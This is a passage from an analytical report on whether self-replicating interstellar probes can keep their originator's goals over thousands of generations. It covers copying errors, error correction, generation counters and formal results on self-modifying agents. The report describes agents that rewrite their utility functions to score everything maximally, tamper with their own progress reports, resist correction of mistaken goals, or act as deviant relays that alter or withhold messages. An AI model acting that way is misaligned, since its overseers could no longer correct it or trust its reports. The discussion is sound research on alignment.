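# Whether Expanding Civilizations Can Keep Their Distant Successors Aligned

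## The question and the distances behind it

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination and sends those copies on to further stars. Nobody has built one. People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence or speculate about humanity's distant future discuss the idea because one successful launch could in principle put a machine at every star in the galaxy. Messages between stars take years at best and many thousands of years at worst, so the civilization that launched the first probe would never deal directly with most of the later ones, which would have to act on whatever goals they inherited. Researchers don't know whether those goals could survive thousands of generations of copying, or what a civilization would do if it thought they could not, and the literature on the problem is small and mostly theoretical.

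The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s, and Robert Freitas explained it for spacecraft designers in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). A universal constructor is a machine that can make any object for which it has instructions and parts. If it has the instructions for making itself and enough parts, it can reproduce. In space, the materials come from a moon or an asteroid. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists what Freitas's design carries: a 443-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical processors, fabricators and a central computer, with six redundant data caches for the machine's description of itself. The seed grows into a factory, which builds new probes. The builders' goals for the probes must be carried in that stored description or in accompanying software.

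Many writers use the term "von Neumann probes", although Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever applied his idea to interstellar travel. They credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib, who proposed such probes in 1974 and asked in the same passage, "What if they start to mutate?"

In discussing Arbib's worry, this report uses "originator" for the civilization, or the governing part of it, that sends out the first probes and whose goals are to be kept. A successor is any machine or colony that the originator or an earlier successor builds. A successor is aligned if it competently pursues the originator's goals and departs from them only by mistake. Suppose a probe that finds complex life is required to report home and do nothing more until it receives instructions, a rule close to one that Barlow (2012) suggested in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*.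 A probe that mines a living planet because it mistook the planet for a barren one is still aligned, but a probe that recognizes the life and mines the planet anyway is not.

Value drift occurs when the goals a system acts on change in a way the originator would not have approved. Changes the originator would have welcomed, such as a better way of telling living planets from dead ones, do not count as drift. A deviant is a successor whose goals have drifted, together with the descendants that inherit the change.

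### Hart's colonists and Tipler's machines

Self-replicating probes became a serious subject because of an argument about why nobody seems to have visited us. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation of many old civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, but Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* recounts that he only asked his lunch companions where everybody was. It was the astronomer Michael Hart who concluded that nobody was there.

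Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He then tried to rule out every explanation except that we are alone in the galaxy. He argued that space travel is not too hard, since a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light and stop again if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. He also argued that there has been enough time, since the galaxy is some ten billion years old. If settlers reached the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and their colonies sent out their own expeditions without pausing, the edge of the settled region would move outward at a tenth of light speed and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double that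 time.

The remaining explanations concerned motive. Perhaps other civilizations prefer contemplation, or blow themselves up. Hart replied that any such explanation has to hold for every species at every stage of its history, because a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. His example was a contemplative people near Vega who had no interest in travel in 600,000 BC, but whose descendants a thousand years later might well feel differently. Hart's case therefore relies on something very like value drift at home, though he did not use the term. It requires only that some colonists keep moving, even if they forget why the first ship left.

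The travellers in Hart's paper are living beings who sleep through the voyage, live for thousands of years, or raise several generations on board. The paper mentions robots once, as a possible crew for a ship that might also carry frozen zygotes, and it contains no self-replicating machines. Encyclopedia summaries nevertheless often describe Hart's expansion as a wave of von Neumann probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) similarly cites him alongside later authors for how fast "self-replicating exploration" could fill the galaxy.

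The physicist Frank Tipler brought machines into the argument in 1980. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in Physics Today from March 1982, the biologist Leonard Ornstein observed that Tipler had replaced Hart's humanoid colonists with machines to avoid the cost and fragility of living crews. Tipler's probe carries a universal constructor, which it uses to copy itself at each star. The originator pays only for the first few probes, enough to make sure that one succeeds. After that the programme runs with "no further expense to the original species", in a passage that the interstellar-flight site Centauri Dreams quoted in April 2026. Tipler concluded that no other civilization exists, because a single such programme anywhere in the galaxy's past would have reached us and no probe is in evidence.

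Tipler's machines were slow, and Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* gives his estimate for exploring the galaxy as about 300 million years. It is unclear what speed he assumed. In a letter to Physics Today, the radio astronomer Frank Drake attributed to him a speed of 100 kilometres per second, which gives about 300 million years for a straight crossing. In his reply there, Tipler put the speed at 30 kilometres per second, which gives a billion years. His argument holds at either speed, because even a billion years is a tenth of the galaxy's age.

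Several of Tipler's critics questioned whether the machines would stay loyal. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos agreed with him that humanity may well be first, but asked in Physics Today, "How could we guarantee the von Neumann machines wouldn't turn on us?" The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that such machines might malfunction and "change their motivations". None of them developed the point much further in their letters. How much room there is for motivations to change depends on the number of generations.

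### Counting the generations

Let each probe fly 10 light-years at a tenth of light speed, which takes 100 years, and then spend another 100 years building and launching its successors. Each step takes 200 years. The frontier, meaning the moving outer edge of the settled region, therefore advances at one-twentieth of light speed. Barlow gives the general rule:

frontier speed = h / (S + h/v)

where h is the length of a hop, v the speed of the probe and S the length of the stop. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. An expansion that starts at one edge reaches the other after 10,000 hops and 2 million years, and one that starts at the centre needs half of each.

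Two million years is about one five-thousandth of the galaxy's age, which is why Hart and Tipler found the absence of visitors so telling. But 10,000 human generations, at 25 years each, would take 250,000 years, nearly the whole history of *Homo sapiens*. A founding event is the settling of a star system by one probe, and each one is an occasion for goals to be passed on wrongly. A colony's lineage is the chain of successors from the originator to that colony. Wiley puts the number of replications in a galaxy-wide mission at about 100 billion, one for each star, but a colony on the far edge inherits its goals only through the 10,000 founding events in its own lineage.

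Those 10,000 steps are needed because the lineage has to cross the distance in hops of 10 light-years. Making enough probes takes far fewer steps. If every existing probe makes one copy, the population doubles, and 37 doublings turn one probe into 137 billion. But building more probes behind the frontier doesn't get anyone to the far side sooner.

An originator worried about long lineages could shorten them by sending its probes farther. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) describes a scheme in which the first probe goes to the nearest star and divides the surrounding volume among its daughters. Each daughter flies to its share and divides it again, until each probe in the last generation has one star. An editorial, *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), cites a calculation by the engineer Alex Ellery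 in which such probes colonize the galaxy in 24 generations and about a million years.

A short lineage requires long flights. A lineage of 24 that had to span 100,000 light-years would need hops averaging over 4,000 light-years, each taking about 42,000 years at a tenth of light speed. Barlow assumes that a probe has a 90% chance of surviving a hop of 100 light-years. If the risk per light-year stayed constant, about one probe in eighty would survive a hop of over 4,000. Eighty launches per arrival may be acceptable to a civilization whose factories build probes without limit. But expansion by a short lineage is a different engineering project from expansion in 10,000 small steps, and neither should be credited with the other's advantages. Barlow's own plan is between the two, with hops of 100 light-years at a hundredth of light speed and stops of 1,000 years, for about 1,000 generations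 and 10 million years.

### Orders that arrive and orders that arrive in time

The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so sending a question and receiving the answer takes about 8.5 years. For Barlow's first ring of colonies, within about 20 light-years, the wait is up to 40 years. Across the width of the galaxy, it is 200,000 years.

None of this puts a successor beyond the reach of orders. Suppose a craft leaves at speed v, and T years later the originator changes its mind and sends a new order at the speed of light, c. At time t after the launch the craft has covered a distance vt and the order has covered c(t − T). The order catches up when the two are equal, which gives

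t = T / (1 − v/c)

For a craft at a tenth of light speed and a delay of 100 years, t is 111 years, and the craft is then about 11 light-years from home. At 99% of light speed with the same delay, t is 10,000 years, and the order reaches the craft 9,900 light-years out. Since v is always less than c, the order eventually arrives if the signal is strong enough and the craft still has a working receiver.

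Supervision is harder, because the originator has to hear about a problem before it can respond. If a successor at the frontier, d light-years out, becomes a deviant, the news takes d years to reach home. The frontier keeps moving outward at some speed u, so the reply catches up with it 2d/(1 − u/c) years after the fault. In the expansion with 10-light-year hops, that is 21 years for a fault 10 light-years out. For a fault 10,000 light-years out, it is about 21,000 years, by which time the deviant can have 105 generations of descendants. A correction arrives within one generation only if the fault lies within about 95 light-years of home. By Barlow's count, about 15,000 stars lie within 100 light-years of Earth, or roughly one in seven million of the galaxy's stars.

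Expanding more slowly seems to help, but how much depends on what causes drift. A generation in Barlow's plan lasts 11,000 years, so by the same arithmetic a correction arrives within one generation out to about 5,400 light-years. If goals change mainly when a machine copies itself, a slow expansion with long hops leaves few copies between inspections. If they change because a machine learns and rebuilds itself, 10,000 years without supervision gives it as much time to drift on a slow frontier as on a fast one.

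Barlow planned for control from Earth. Each colony in his scheme reports to its parent colony and takes instructions from it. Every 100 years the innermost colonies ask Earth, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, they send an instruction down the tree of colonies to build no more probes. This would work well if the originator had died out or lost interest, but it does much less about drift, because only successors that still want to obey the instruction will stop. A deviant colony partway along the relay could also alter or withhold messages in either direction.

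### Four questions

So the originator has to settle most of what its successors will want before they leave, and the problem then divides into four.

Arbib's question about mutation was whether each copy carries exactly the same goals as its parent, and most of the early debate focused on this question. The usual answer is error correction, which stores or processes information redundantly so that the machine can find and undo random faults. One can calculate whether this is enough over 10,000 generations.

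A system's goals may change as it learns and redesigns itself. Perfect copying does not prevent this, because the parent may have changed before it makes the copy. Much depends on how intelligent the probes are. Barlow thought that they would need great skill within narrow limits, and that it might be wise to cap their intelligence. He also wanted to send them upgrades, and admitted that this would make the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. Wiley assumed minds at least equal to ours, which ought to notice when one of their offspring is badly abnormal. They probably would, but a mind that can judge its offspring's goals can also reconsider its own, and Wiley's argument does not cover that case. If the goals did stay fixed, the result would be lock-in, a state in which some feature of a civilization, such as its values, has become very likely to last for a very long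 time.

A rare fault may not stay rare if competition favours the machines that have it, because they spread faster or take resources from the others. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, who wrote to Physics Today, expected some probes to cannibalize others, which are a richer and more convenient source of parts than raw rock. They thought any mechanism that prevented this would eventually break down.

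An originator that doubted the answers to the other three questions could limit how far its machines travel. Benford guessed in Physics Today that a prudent society would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home, or around 1,000 light-years. Even that limit would leave it with little control, since a question and answer over 1,000 light-years takes 2,000 years. The originator could also do without replication. Valdes and Freitas found that ordinary probes, which visit one star each and never reproduce, return information faster than replicators in any programme of fewer than about 1,000 stars, out to roughly 100 light-years. A civilization that only wanted to know its neighbourhood would therefore lose little by refusing to build replicators. One that wanted to expand across the galaxy would have to trust its successors or stay at home, and if it stayed at home, there would be no trace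 of it for Hart or Tipler to find.

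## Mathematical models of copying errors

Kowald, a researcher on ageing, made the most explicit mathematical case against long lineages in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016). The paper argued that self-replicating probes would fail after a few dozen generations, because each generation would build the next with slightly worse tools. Digital error correction, however, can keep stored data intact for a billion years with modest overhead. The first argument is largely about the probe's tools and the second about its data, and neither alone establishes whether an originator's goals would survive.

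### Machines that build worse machines

Kowald took his idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins by following genetic instructions. They contain proteins themselves, so they also build parts of new ribosomes, and they sometimes make mistakes. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists realised that a slightly faulty ribosome might build a faultier one, and so on until protein production collapsed. They called this an error catastrophe, and it could happen even if the DNA stayed perfect.

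Similarly, a probe's factory has cutting, weighing and welding machines of limited accuracy, which have to make the next set of machines. Kowald stresses that the resulting decline can occur without a single bit changing in the probe's computers.

He admits that nobody knows enough about self-replicating machinery to model it realistically, and offers a toy model instead. Let S(n) be how well a probe of generation n functions, as a share of the original design. Each replication preserves a fraction q of it:

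S(n) = q^n

A worse probe takes longer to copy itself, and below some critical level S_d it cannot do so at all. The replication time is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall pace. As S(n) falls towards S_d, the denominator approaches zero and the replication time grows without limit.

Kowald assumes that each copy loses 5% of its parent's function (q = 0.95), that replication fails below 10% of the original function (S_d = 0.1), and that the first replication takes 500 years, which makes k equal to 425. Stars are 5 light-years apart and probes fly at 1% of light speed, so each flight also takes 500 years. With these values, the 20th replication takes about 1,600 years, the 40th about 15,000 and the 44th about 91,000. The 45th fails because 0.95^45 is just under 0.1. The probes cover their first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000, and they never reach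 225 light-years. With perfect copying, they would have reached that distance in 45,000 years.

These results depend almost entirely on q. A lineage ends when q^n falls to S_d, so with Kowald's threshold it lasts about 2.3/f generations, where f is the fraction lost in each. To last 10,000 generations, it could lose no more than 0.023% per generation. Kowald's 5% is an illustration, not a measurement. Even at 5%, the 24-generation expansion that Ellery calculated would not reach the catastrophe, since 0.95^24 is 0.29, which is above the threshold.

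The toy model also leaves out half of the biology. Mathematical studies of ribosomes found two possible outcomes. Below a critical accuracy the ribosomes get worse until they fail, but above it their error rate settles at a stable level, and living cells normally operate above it. A slightly different equation shows how this can happen. Let e(n) be the imprecision of generation n, and suppose that each new generation adds some fresh imprecision a and inherits a fraction b of its parent's:

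e(n+1) = a + b × e(n)

Imprecision grows forever if b is 1 or more, but settles at a/(1 − b) if b is less than 1. For example, if a is 1% and b is one half, it settles at 2%. In Kowald's equations, by contrast, each generation passes on every loss in full, and nothing repairs it.

A factory can keep b small by calibrating its tools against a standard independent of its parent's tools. A given kind of atom emits the same wavelengths of light at every star, so every generation can check its length measurements against them. Ellery (2025) suggests in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that precision measurement and calibration may keep manufacturing accurate over the generations, but he does not model this in the paper.

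Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but he argues that none would want to. He assumes that any civilization has finite resources and members with finite lifespans, lasting a few thousand years at most even if the species had abolished ageing. At his assumed speeds, a probe needs 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away without any loss of function. More distant systems also matter less as military threats and as sources of new discoveries. Engineers would therefore design for quick replication and leave out some quality checks, which take time and need machines of their own. Kowald sketches a curve of replication time against accuracy in which replication is fastest on the side of the critical threshold that leads to catastrophe, and concludes that a rational design always ends there.

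The curve has no numbers on it. Sloppy parts also waste time when they fail, and without data on both kinds of loss nobody can say which side of the threshold the minimum falls on. The argument about motive has the weakness that Hart saw in all such arguments, since it must hold for every civilization that ever builds probes. It applies least to a civilization concerned about its distant successors, because caring what its probes will be doing after 10,000 generations requires the long view that Kowald thinks nobody would take.

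Even if Kowald is right, his catastrophe is a loss of the ability to build, not value drift. He writes that robotic probes "will never change their minds or question their mission", so the last of them would still have the goals that the originator gave the first. An originator that feared deviants might even welcome a built-in limit at 225 light-years.

### Keeping the data intact

If a probe's goals are stored as digital data, whether they survive copying is mostly a question for information theory. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) applies that theory to values. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could preserve detailed goals for millions of years or more. Its argument about storage relies on a theorem that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

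Shannon considered messages that pass through a channel which corrupts some of the symbols at random. Storage is a channel of this kind, from the present to the future. He proved that every such channel has a capacity, and that a sender who adds enough redundancy to stay below it can make the chance of an error as small as desired, provided the message is long enough. The proportion of redundancy does not have to grow as the chance of error shrinks. For a store that flips each bit with probability p, the capacity per stored bit is

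C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If 1% of the bits flip, C is 0.92, so about 9% extra storage is enough in principle. Shannon's proof does not show how to construct codes that achieve this, but Forethought notes that the best modern codes come close to the limit.

Keeping several complete copies and taking a majority vote is much less efficient, but easier to analyze by hand. Suppose that the goals, with everything a successor needs to interpret them, take up 10^18 bits, or 125,000 terabytes. Each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance (p = 10^-12) of flipping each day. Once a day, the computer compares the copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value. A bit is permanently corrupted only if most of its copies flip between resets.

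Let p be the chance that one copy of a bit flips on a given day. With three copies, the bit is corrupted if at least two flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 3p². With five copies, at least three must flip, and there are ten possible combinations of three, so the chance is about 10p³. A billion years has 3.65 × 10^11 days, so a store of 10^18 bits has 3.65 × 10^29 occasions for a bit to be corrupted.

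| Copies of each bit | Daily chance that a bit goes wrong | Wrong bits expected after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-12 | about a quarter of the store |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-24 | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 10^-35 | 0.000004 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-47 | about 10^-17 |

With five copies, the chance that even one bit is wrong at the end is thus about four in a million. The fault rate is an assumption, but Forethought cites a calculation that gives a similar answer with a rate 15 times higher, based on figures for ordinary computer memory. In that calculation, three copies of a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) also leave a million errors or more, while five copies give a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte survives a billion years.

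The same calculation allows for accidents that wipe out an entire storage site. If each of five sites has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any particular day, and a failed site is replaced within a day, the chance that the five never all fail at once in a billion years is 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a lot for all of a civilization's data but little for the small part that specifies its goals.

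A probe also has to compute with its data, and an error in one step can spoil the steps that follow. In 1952, von Neumann proposed carrying out each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common result. Because errors become exponentially rarer as hardware is added, a computation of w steps needs redundancy in proportion to log w, so squaring the length of the computation only doubles the redundancy of each step. The total work grows as w log w. The components that take the vote are unreliable too, and the method works only if their fault rate is below a threshold. This threshold is similar to the critical accuracy for ribosomes, but ordinary electronics is far more accurate than the method requires.

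### Faults that strike together

These results come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the faults are independent. Forethought considers independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger ones, such as a meteor hitting the computer. Even a slight correlation between faults can greatly increase the number of errors. Suppose that one fault in a billion strikes all five copies of a bit together. The daily chance that a given bit goes wrong is then at least 10^-21, and after a billion years the store has about 365 million wrong bits. That is several hundred times as many as three independent copies would leave, and adding a sixth or seventh copy vulnerable to the same fault would not help.

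Forethought's remedy is to keep backups far apart. Forethought also says that large accidents are usually easy to notice, because they have a visible cause or because the system stops working. Separating backups suits a planet or a settled star system, where a spare copy is always within reach. But at every founding event the goals have to pass through a single spacecraft. For the century or so of the voyage, all the copies on board are in the same hull and exposed to the same radiation, and the nearest backup is light-years away. The six data caches in Freitas's design would protect a probe against the failure of any one of them, but not against something that damages all six.

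After arriving, a probe could request the data from its parent again. Over a distance of 10 light-years this would take 20 years, which is acceptable if the probe still works well enough to compare the two versions. Resending the data would not fix a flaw that the probe shares with its parent, such as a bug in the program that resets the copies, because the parent would send the bug too.

Kowald's argument about hardware applies here too, because the table assumes that the fault rate p stays constant for a billion years. If the factories that make the memory lose precision from one generation to the next, p will rise. With five copies, the chance of a wrong bit rises as p³, so a tenfold increase in p makes a wrong bit a thousand times more likely. Digital error correction over many generations therefore depends on accurate manufacturing. In 2025 Ellery claimed that error-correcting codes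 and a cap on the number of generations would eliminate Kowald's catastrophe, but codes cannot repair a decline in the hardware that leaves the data unchanged. Ellery's separate suggestion about calibration is a better answer to Kowald.

All of these methods also assume that the data are discrete, like the ones and zeros of a digital computer. Forethought points out that almost all AI runs on discrete numbers today, and that a digital machine can imitate an analogue one to any desired precision. Even so, one of the more detailed designs for a self-replicator, in Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, is partly analogue. The machine would replicate on the Moon and print its own electronics. It could make vacuum tubes from lunar materials, but a conventional processor made of them would be enormous. So it would print analogue neural networks, whose behaviour depends on the strength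 of the connections between their parts.

Ellery and Eiben want to fix those connections in advance so that the machines cannot learn anything unplanned. But printed circuits vary, so each one needs some adjustment after manufacture, a conflict they call a "quandary". In such a machine, a small manufacturing error could change how a successor behaves even if its digital instructions were perfect. An originator would have good reason to use digital systems to control a probe's conduct, though that would not protect against changes that come from learning.

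### Rejecting bad copies

Another approach is to accept that faults will occur but prevent faulty offspring from starting work. Tipler suggested building in restrictions to do this, and Wiley argues that a simple checksum might be enough to keep any mutant from starting. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the data. The new probe recalculates it and does not start if the result is different. With a well-designed 256-bit checksum, a random corruption has about a one in 10^77 chance of going undetected.

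Even with a checksum of that length, the hardware that makes the comparison and acts on the result can fail. A parent whose goals change before it copies itself can also calculate a new checksum that matches the new goals. The originator could guard against this by building its own checksum permanently into every probe, but then no successor could install an upgrade that the originator had not approved, and approval might take thousands of years to arrive.

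Wiley also compares runaway probes to cancer. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many as the replications in a galaxy-wide mission, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour. He infers that the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy is about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers improve on nature. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) attributes around 30% of deaths in developed countries to cancer, so on Wiley's reasoning the risk for the whole mission is about three in a million.

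This counts copies but ignores how many are made in sequence. Ordinary human cells stop after about 50 divisions, whereas a lineage that crosses the galaxy in short hops goes through 10,000 replications in a row, and a fault in any of them passes to all later copies. The line of egg and sperm cells that connects people to their distant ancestors is a closer match, and it has accumulated a great many changes over 10,000 human generations. Cells in a body also have neighbours and an immune system that can detect and destroy abnormal cells within days, but a probe's nearest neighbour is years away.

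Ellery also mentions Peto's paradox, the finding that larger and longer-lived species do not get more cancer than smaller ones, although their bodies go through many more cell divisions. The chance of cancer per division therefore differs between species, so the human rate does not carry over to probes. But the usual explanation is that large animals evolved stronger defences, which supports Wiley's broader point that better safeguards can make up for larger numbers.

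### Limiting the number of generations

Ellery's 2022 paper considers a safeguard modeled on the limit to cell division. Telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes, get shorter each time a cell divides. When they become too short, usually after 40 to 60 divisions, the cell stops dividing. Biologists call this maximum the Hayflick limit. A probe could carry a counter that limits copying in the same way. Each daughter's counter would start one lower than its parent's, and a probe whose counter had reached zero would build no more probes.

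Most of the safeguards that Ellery and Eiben proposed for the Moon would not work between the stars. For example, their machines would need sodium and chlorine from Earth, so people could stop replication by withholding supplies, but an interstellar probe has no such supply line. Ellery thinks error correction is the only earlier approach that would apply. Like error correction, a counter has the advantage of travelling with the machine.

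The counter would have to start high enough to let the mission finish. According to Centauri Dreams, Ellery's 24-generation expansion produces 424 billion probes, which matches a population that triples each generation (1 + 3 + 9 + ... + 3^24). A limit of 24 would therefore be enough for a mission with very long hops. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years would require a limit of 10,000, which would do very little to contain deviant probes. A deviant that appeared halfway across would have 5,000 generations left and could spread for another 50,000 light-years.

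Random copying faults in the counter are easy to guard against, because a counter that goes up to 10,000 needs only 14 bits, and a probe can store as many copies of it as necessary. But a rare failure could still spread, as happens in cancer. Most healthy body cells do not make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, yet it is active in 85–90% of human tumours, and most of the rest lengthen their telomeres in another way. The proportion is so high because cells that cannot restore their telomeres eventually stop dividing, so only cells that can restore them form large tumours. Similarly, once all the working counters in a region had reached zero, every probe still replicating would be one whose counter had failed.

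Ellery concludes that "counting mechanisms are vulnerable to cancerous runaway". This fits poorly with his later claim that limits on generations help to prevent mutation. Such limits would give mutations fewer chances to occur, but would not keep the goals of the remaining generations intact. A deviant intelligent enough to find its own counter could also reset it.

### How reliable the copying has to be

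An originator that wants nearly all of its colonies to stay aligned needs much less reliable copying than one that cannot tolerate a single deviant. Let m be the probability that a founding event passes the goals on wrongly. A lineage then stays intact for n generations with probability (1 − m)^n. For 99% of lineages to be intact after 10,000 generations, m must be at most about one in a million.

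However, a galaxy-wide mission has about 100 billion founding events. With m at one in a million, about 100,000 of them produce a new deviation, which passes to all the descendants of the colony where it arose. The expected number of new deviations is less than one only if m is below 10^-11. At 10^-11, the chance of at least one is still 63%. To be 99% sure of having none, an originator would need m to be about 10^-13, ten million times lower than the rate that keeps 99% of lineages intact.

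Keeping 99% of successors aligned may well be enough if deviants only misuse their own star systems, but if a single deviant could spread at the expense of its neighbours, the originator would need to prevent every one.

Even the stricter requirement can be met for random faults in stored data. With five copies of each bit, the chance that any of the 10^18 bits goes wrong during a 200-year generation is about 7 × 10^-13. Colonies must also preserve their goals after they are founded, and the risk of error is larger in that period. If 100 billion colonies each store the data this way for an average of a million years, the expected number of wrong bits across all of them is about 365. Seven copies would reduce that number to about 10^-9. Most wrong bits would not change a goal.

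It is harder for an originator to show that flaws affecting every copy are rare enough. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in N trials, engineers need about 3N trials without seeing it. Showing that m is below one in a million would therefore take three million test foundings, and showing that it is below 10^-11 would take 300 billion, more than Wiley's count of stars in the galaxy. For random memory faults, engineers can avoid running so many trials by testing single components and multiplying the probabilities, but this does not work for a design flaw that all the copies share, because the copies would not fail independently.

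## Formal results on whether an agent can trust what it builds

Error correction protects goals against accidents, but a successor intelligent enough to redesign itself could also change its goals on purpose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal-directed system will try to keep its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this tendency goal-content integrity. The same reasoning applies to a system's offspring. A probe with the goal of protecting living planets would expect fewer of them to survive if it built daughter probes without that goal.

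If Omohundro was right, the originator would need to get the goals right only once, and its successors would then protect them without supervision. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized his argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for some kinds of agent and fails badly for others.

### When an agent has a reason to keep its goals

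In their model, an agent has a utility function that gives what happens at each step a score between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent acts on the world and may also choose a new utility function for its next version. It prefers the action with the highest expected total score, discounted by a factor γ per step. How it modifies itself depends on how it calculates that total.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is therefore to adopt a function that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program told to win at chess that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make this change. The program then has no further incentive to win.

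An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its current utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it behaves. It is therefore indifferent to changes in its own code and may wreck itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also scores the future with its current function, but foresees that a changed version of itself will act differently. It values an action at

E[u_t + γ × V_t(π_{t+1})]

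where u_t is the score by its current function, π_{t+1} is the policy that the action installs for the next step, and V_t is the value of following that policy, again judged by the current function.

Suppose a probe's goal is to survey planets, each step is a year and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the probe can earn at most 1 a year, the highest possible discounted total is 100. Honest surveying would earn 0.6 a year, for a total of 60. A hedonistic probe rewrites its goal because it expects to earn 100 by doing so. A realistic probe leaves its goal alone because it foresees that the rewritten machine would have no reason to survey anything and would earn close to nothing by the present goal.

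Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only modify itself in ways that leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function. They admit that the good performance of such agents is "nearly tautological", because the agents are defined as maximising the right thing. The proof also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of self-deception. For example, a chess-playing agent could tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

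The discounting also matters for long lineages. At 1% a year, everything after the first 2,000 years, or ten generations of 200 years, makes up about two billionths of the total discounted value. A perfect optimiser would still keep its goals, but a successor that ignored differences that small would have no reason to care what its more distant descendants wanted. An originator would therefore need probes that discount far more slowly.

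Even a realistic agent has drawbacks for an originator that might change its mind, because goal-content integrity preserves the originator's mistakes as well as its intentions. If the initial utility function is wrong, the agent will resist correction. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

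### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

The realistic agent can foresee what its modified self will do. A parent probe usually can't, because it builds successors for situations it hasn't met, and they may be more capable than it is. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", the requirement that a theory of trust allow for successors whose decisions the parent can't predict. The parent then has to base its trust on how the successor makes decisions.

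Proof looks like the most secure basis for such trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. Let T be a mathematical theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The parent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It would reason like this:

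1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. So if the successor takes b, T proves that b is safe.
3. So b is safe.

To get from line 2 to line 3, the parent needs the principle "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every b, since it doesn't know which actions the successor will take. Because the parent acts only on what T proves, T has to prove the principle.

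Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and □P for the same claim expressed inside T as a statement of arithmetic. The theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves this statement, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory can then prove that T does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "P is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

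Let P be "b is safe". If T proved the parent's principle for every b, it would also prove that every b is safe, including the strip-mining of an inhabited planet, so the safety rule would forbid nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the extreme case, showing that a reasoner that proves "if I prove this, it is true" about a contradiction is inconsistent. The Löbian obstacle is that a theory that proves only truths cannot give general approval to agents that rely on the same theory.

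If T proves only truths, every action the successor takes will be safe, but the parent can't prove this. A parent that stuck to its rule would therefore never build a general-purpose successor, and the expansion would stop even though no successor had deviated. The same difficulty arises within a single machine, because a probe that plans to rely on its own later decisions is trusting a future reasoner that uses T. Restricting the agent to short proofs doesn't help, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

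### A countdown of theories

One way around this problem is for every parent to reason in a stronger theory than its offspring. Let T₁ be an ordinary theory T₀ plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can complete the three-line argument for a successor that reasons in T₀, because the principle it needs is now an axiom. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the axiom is about a weaker theory.

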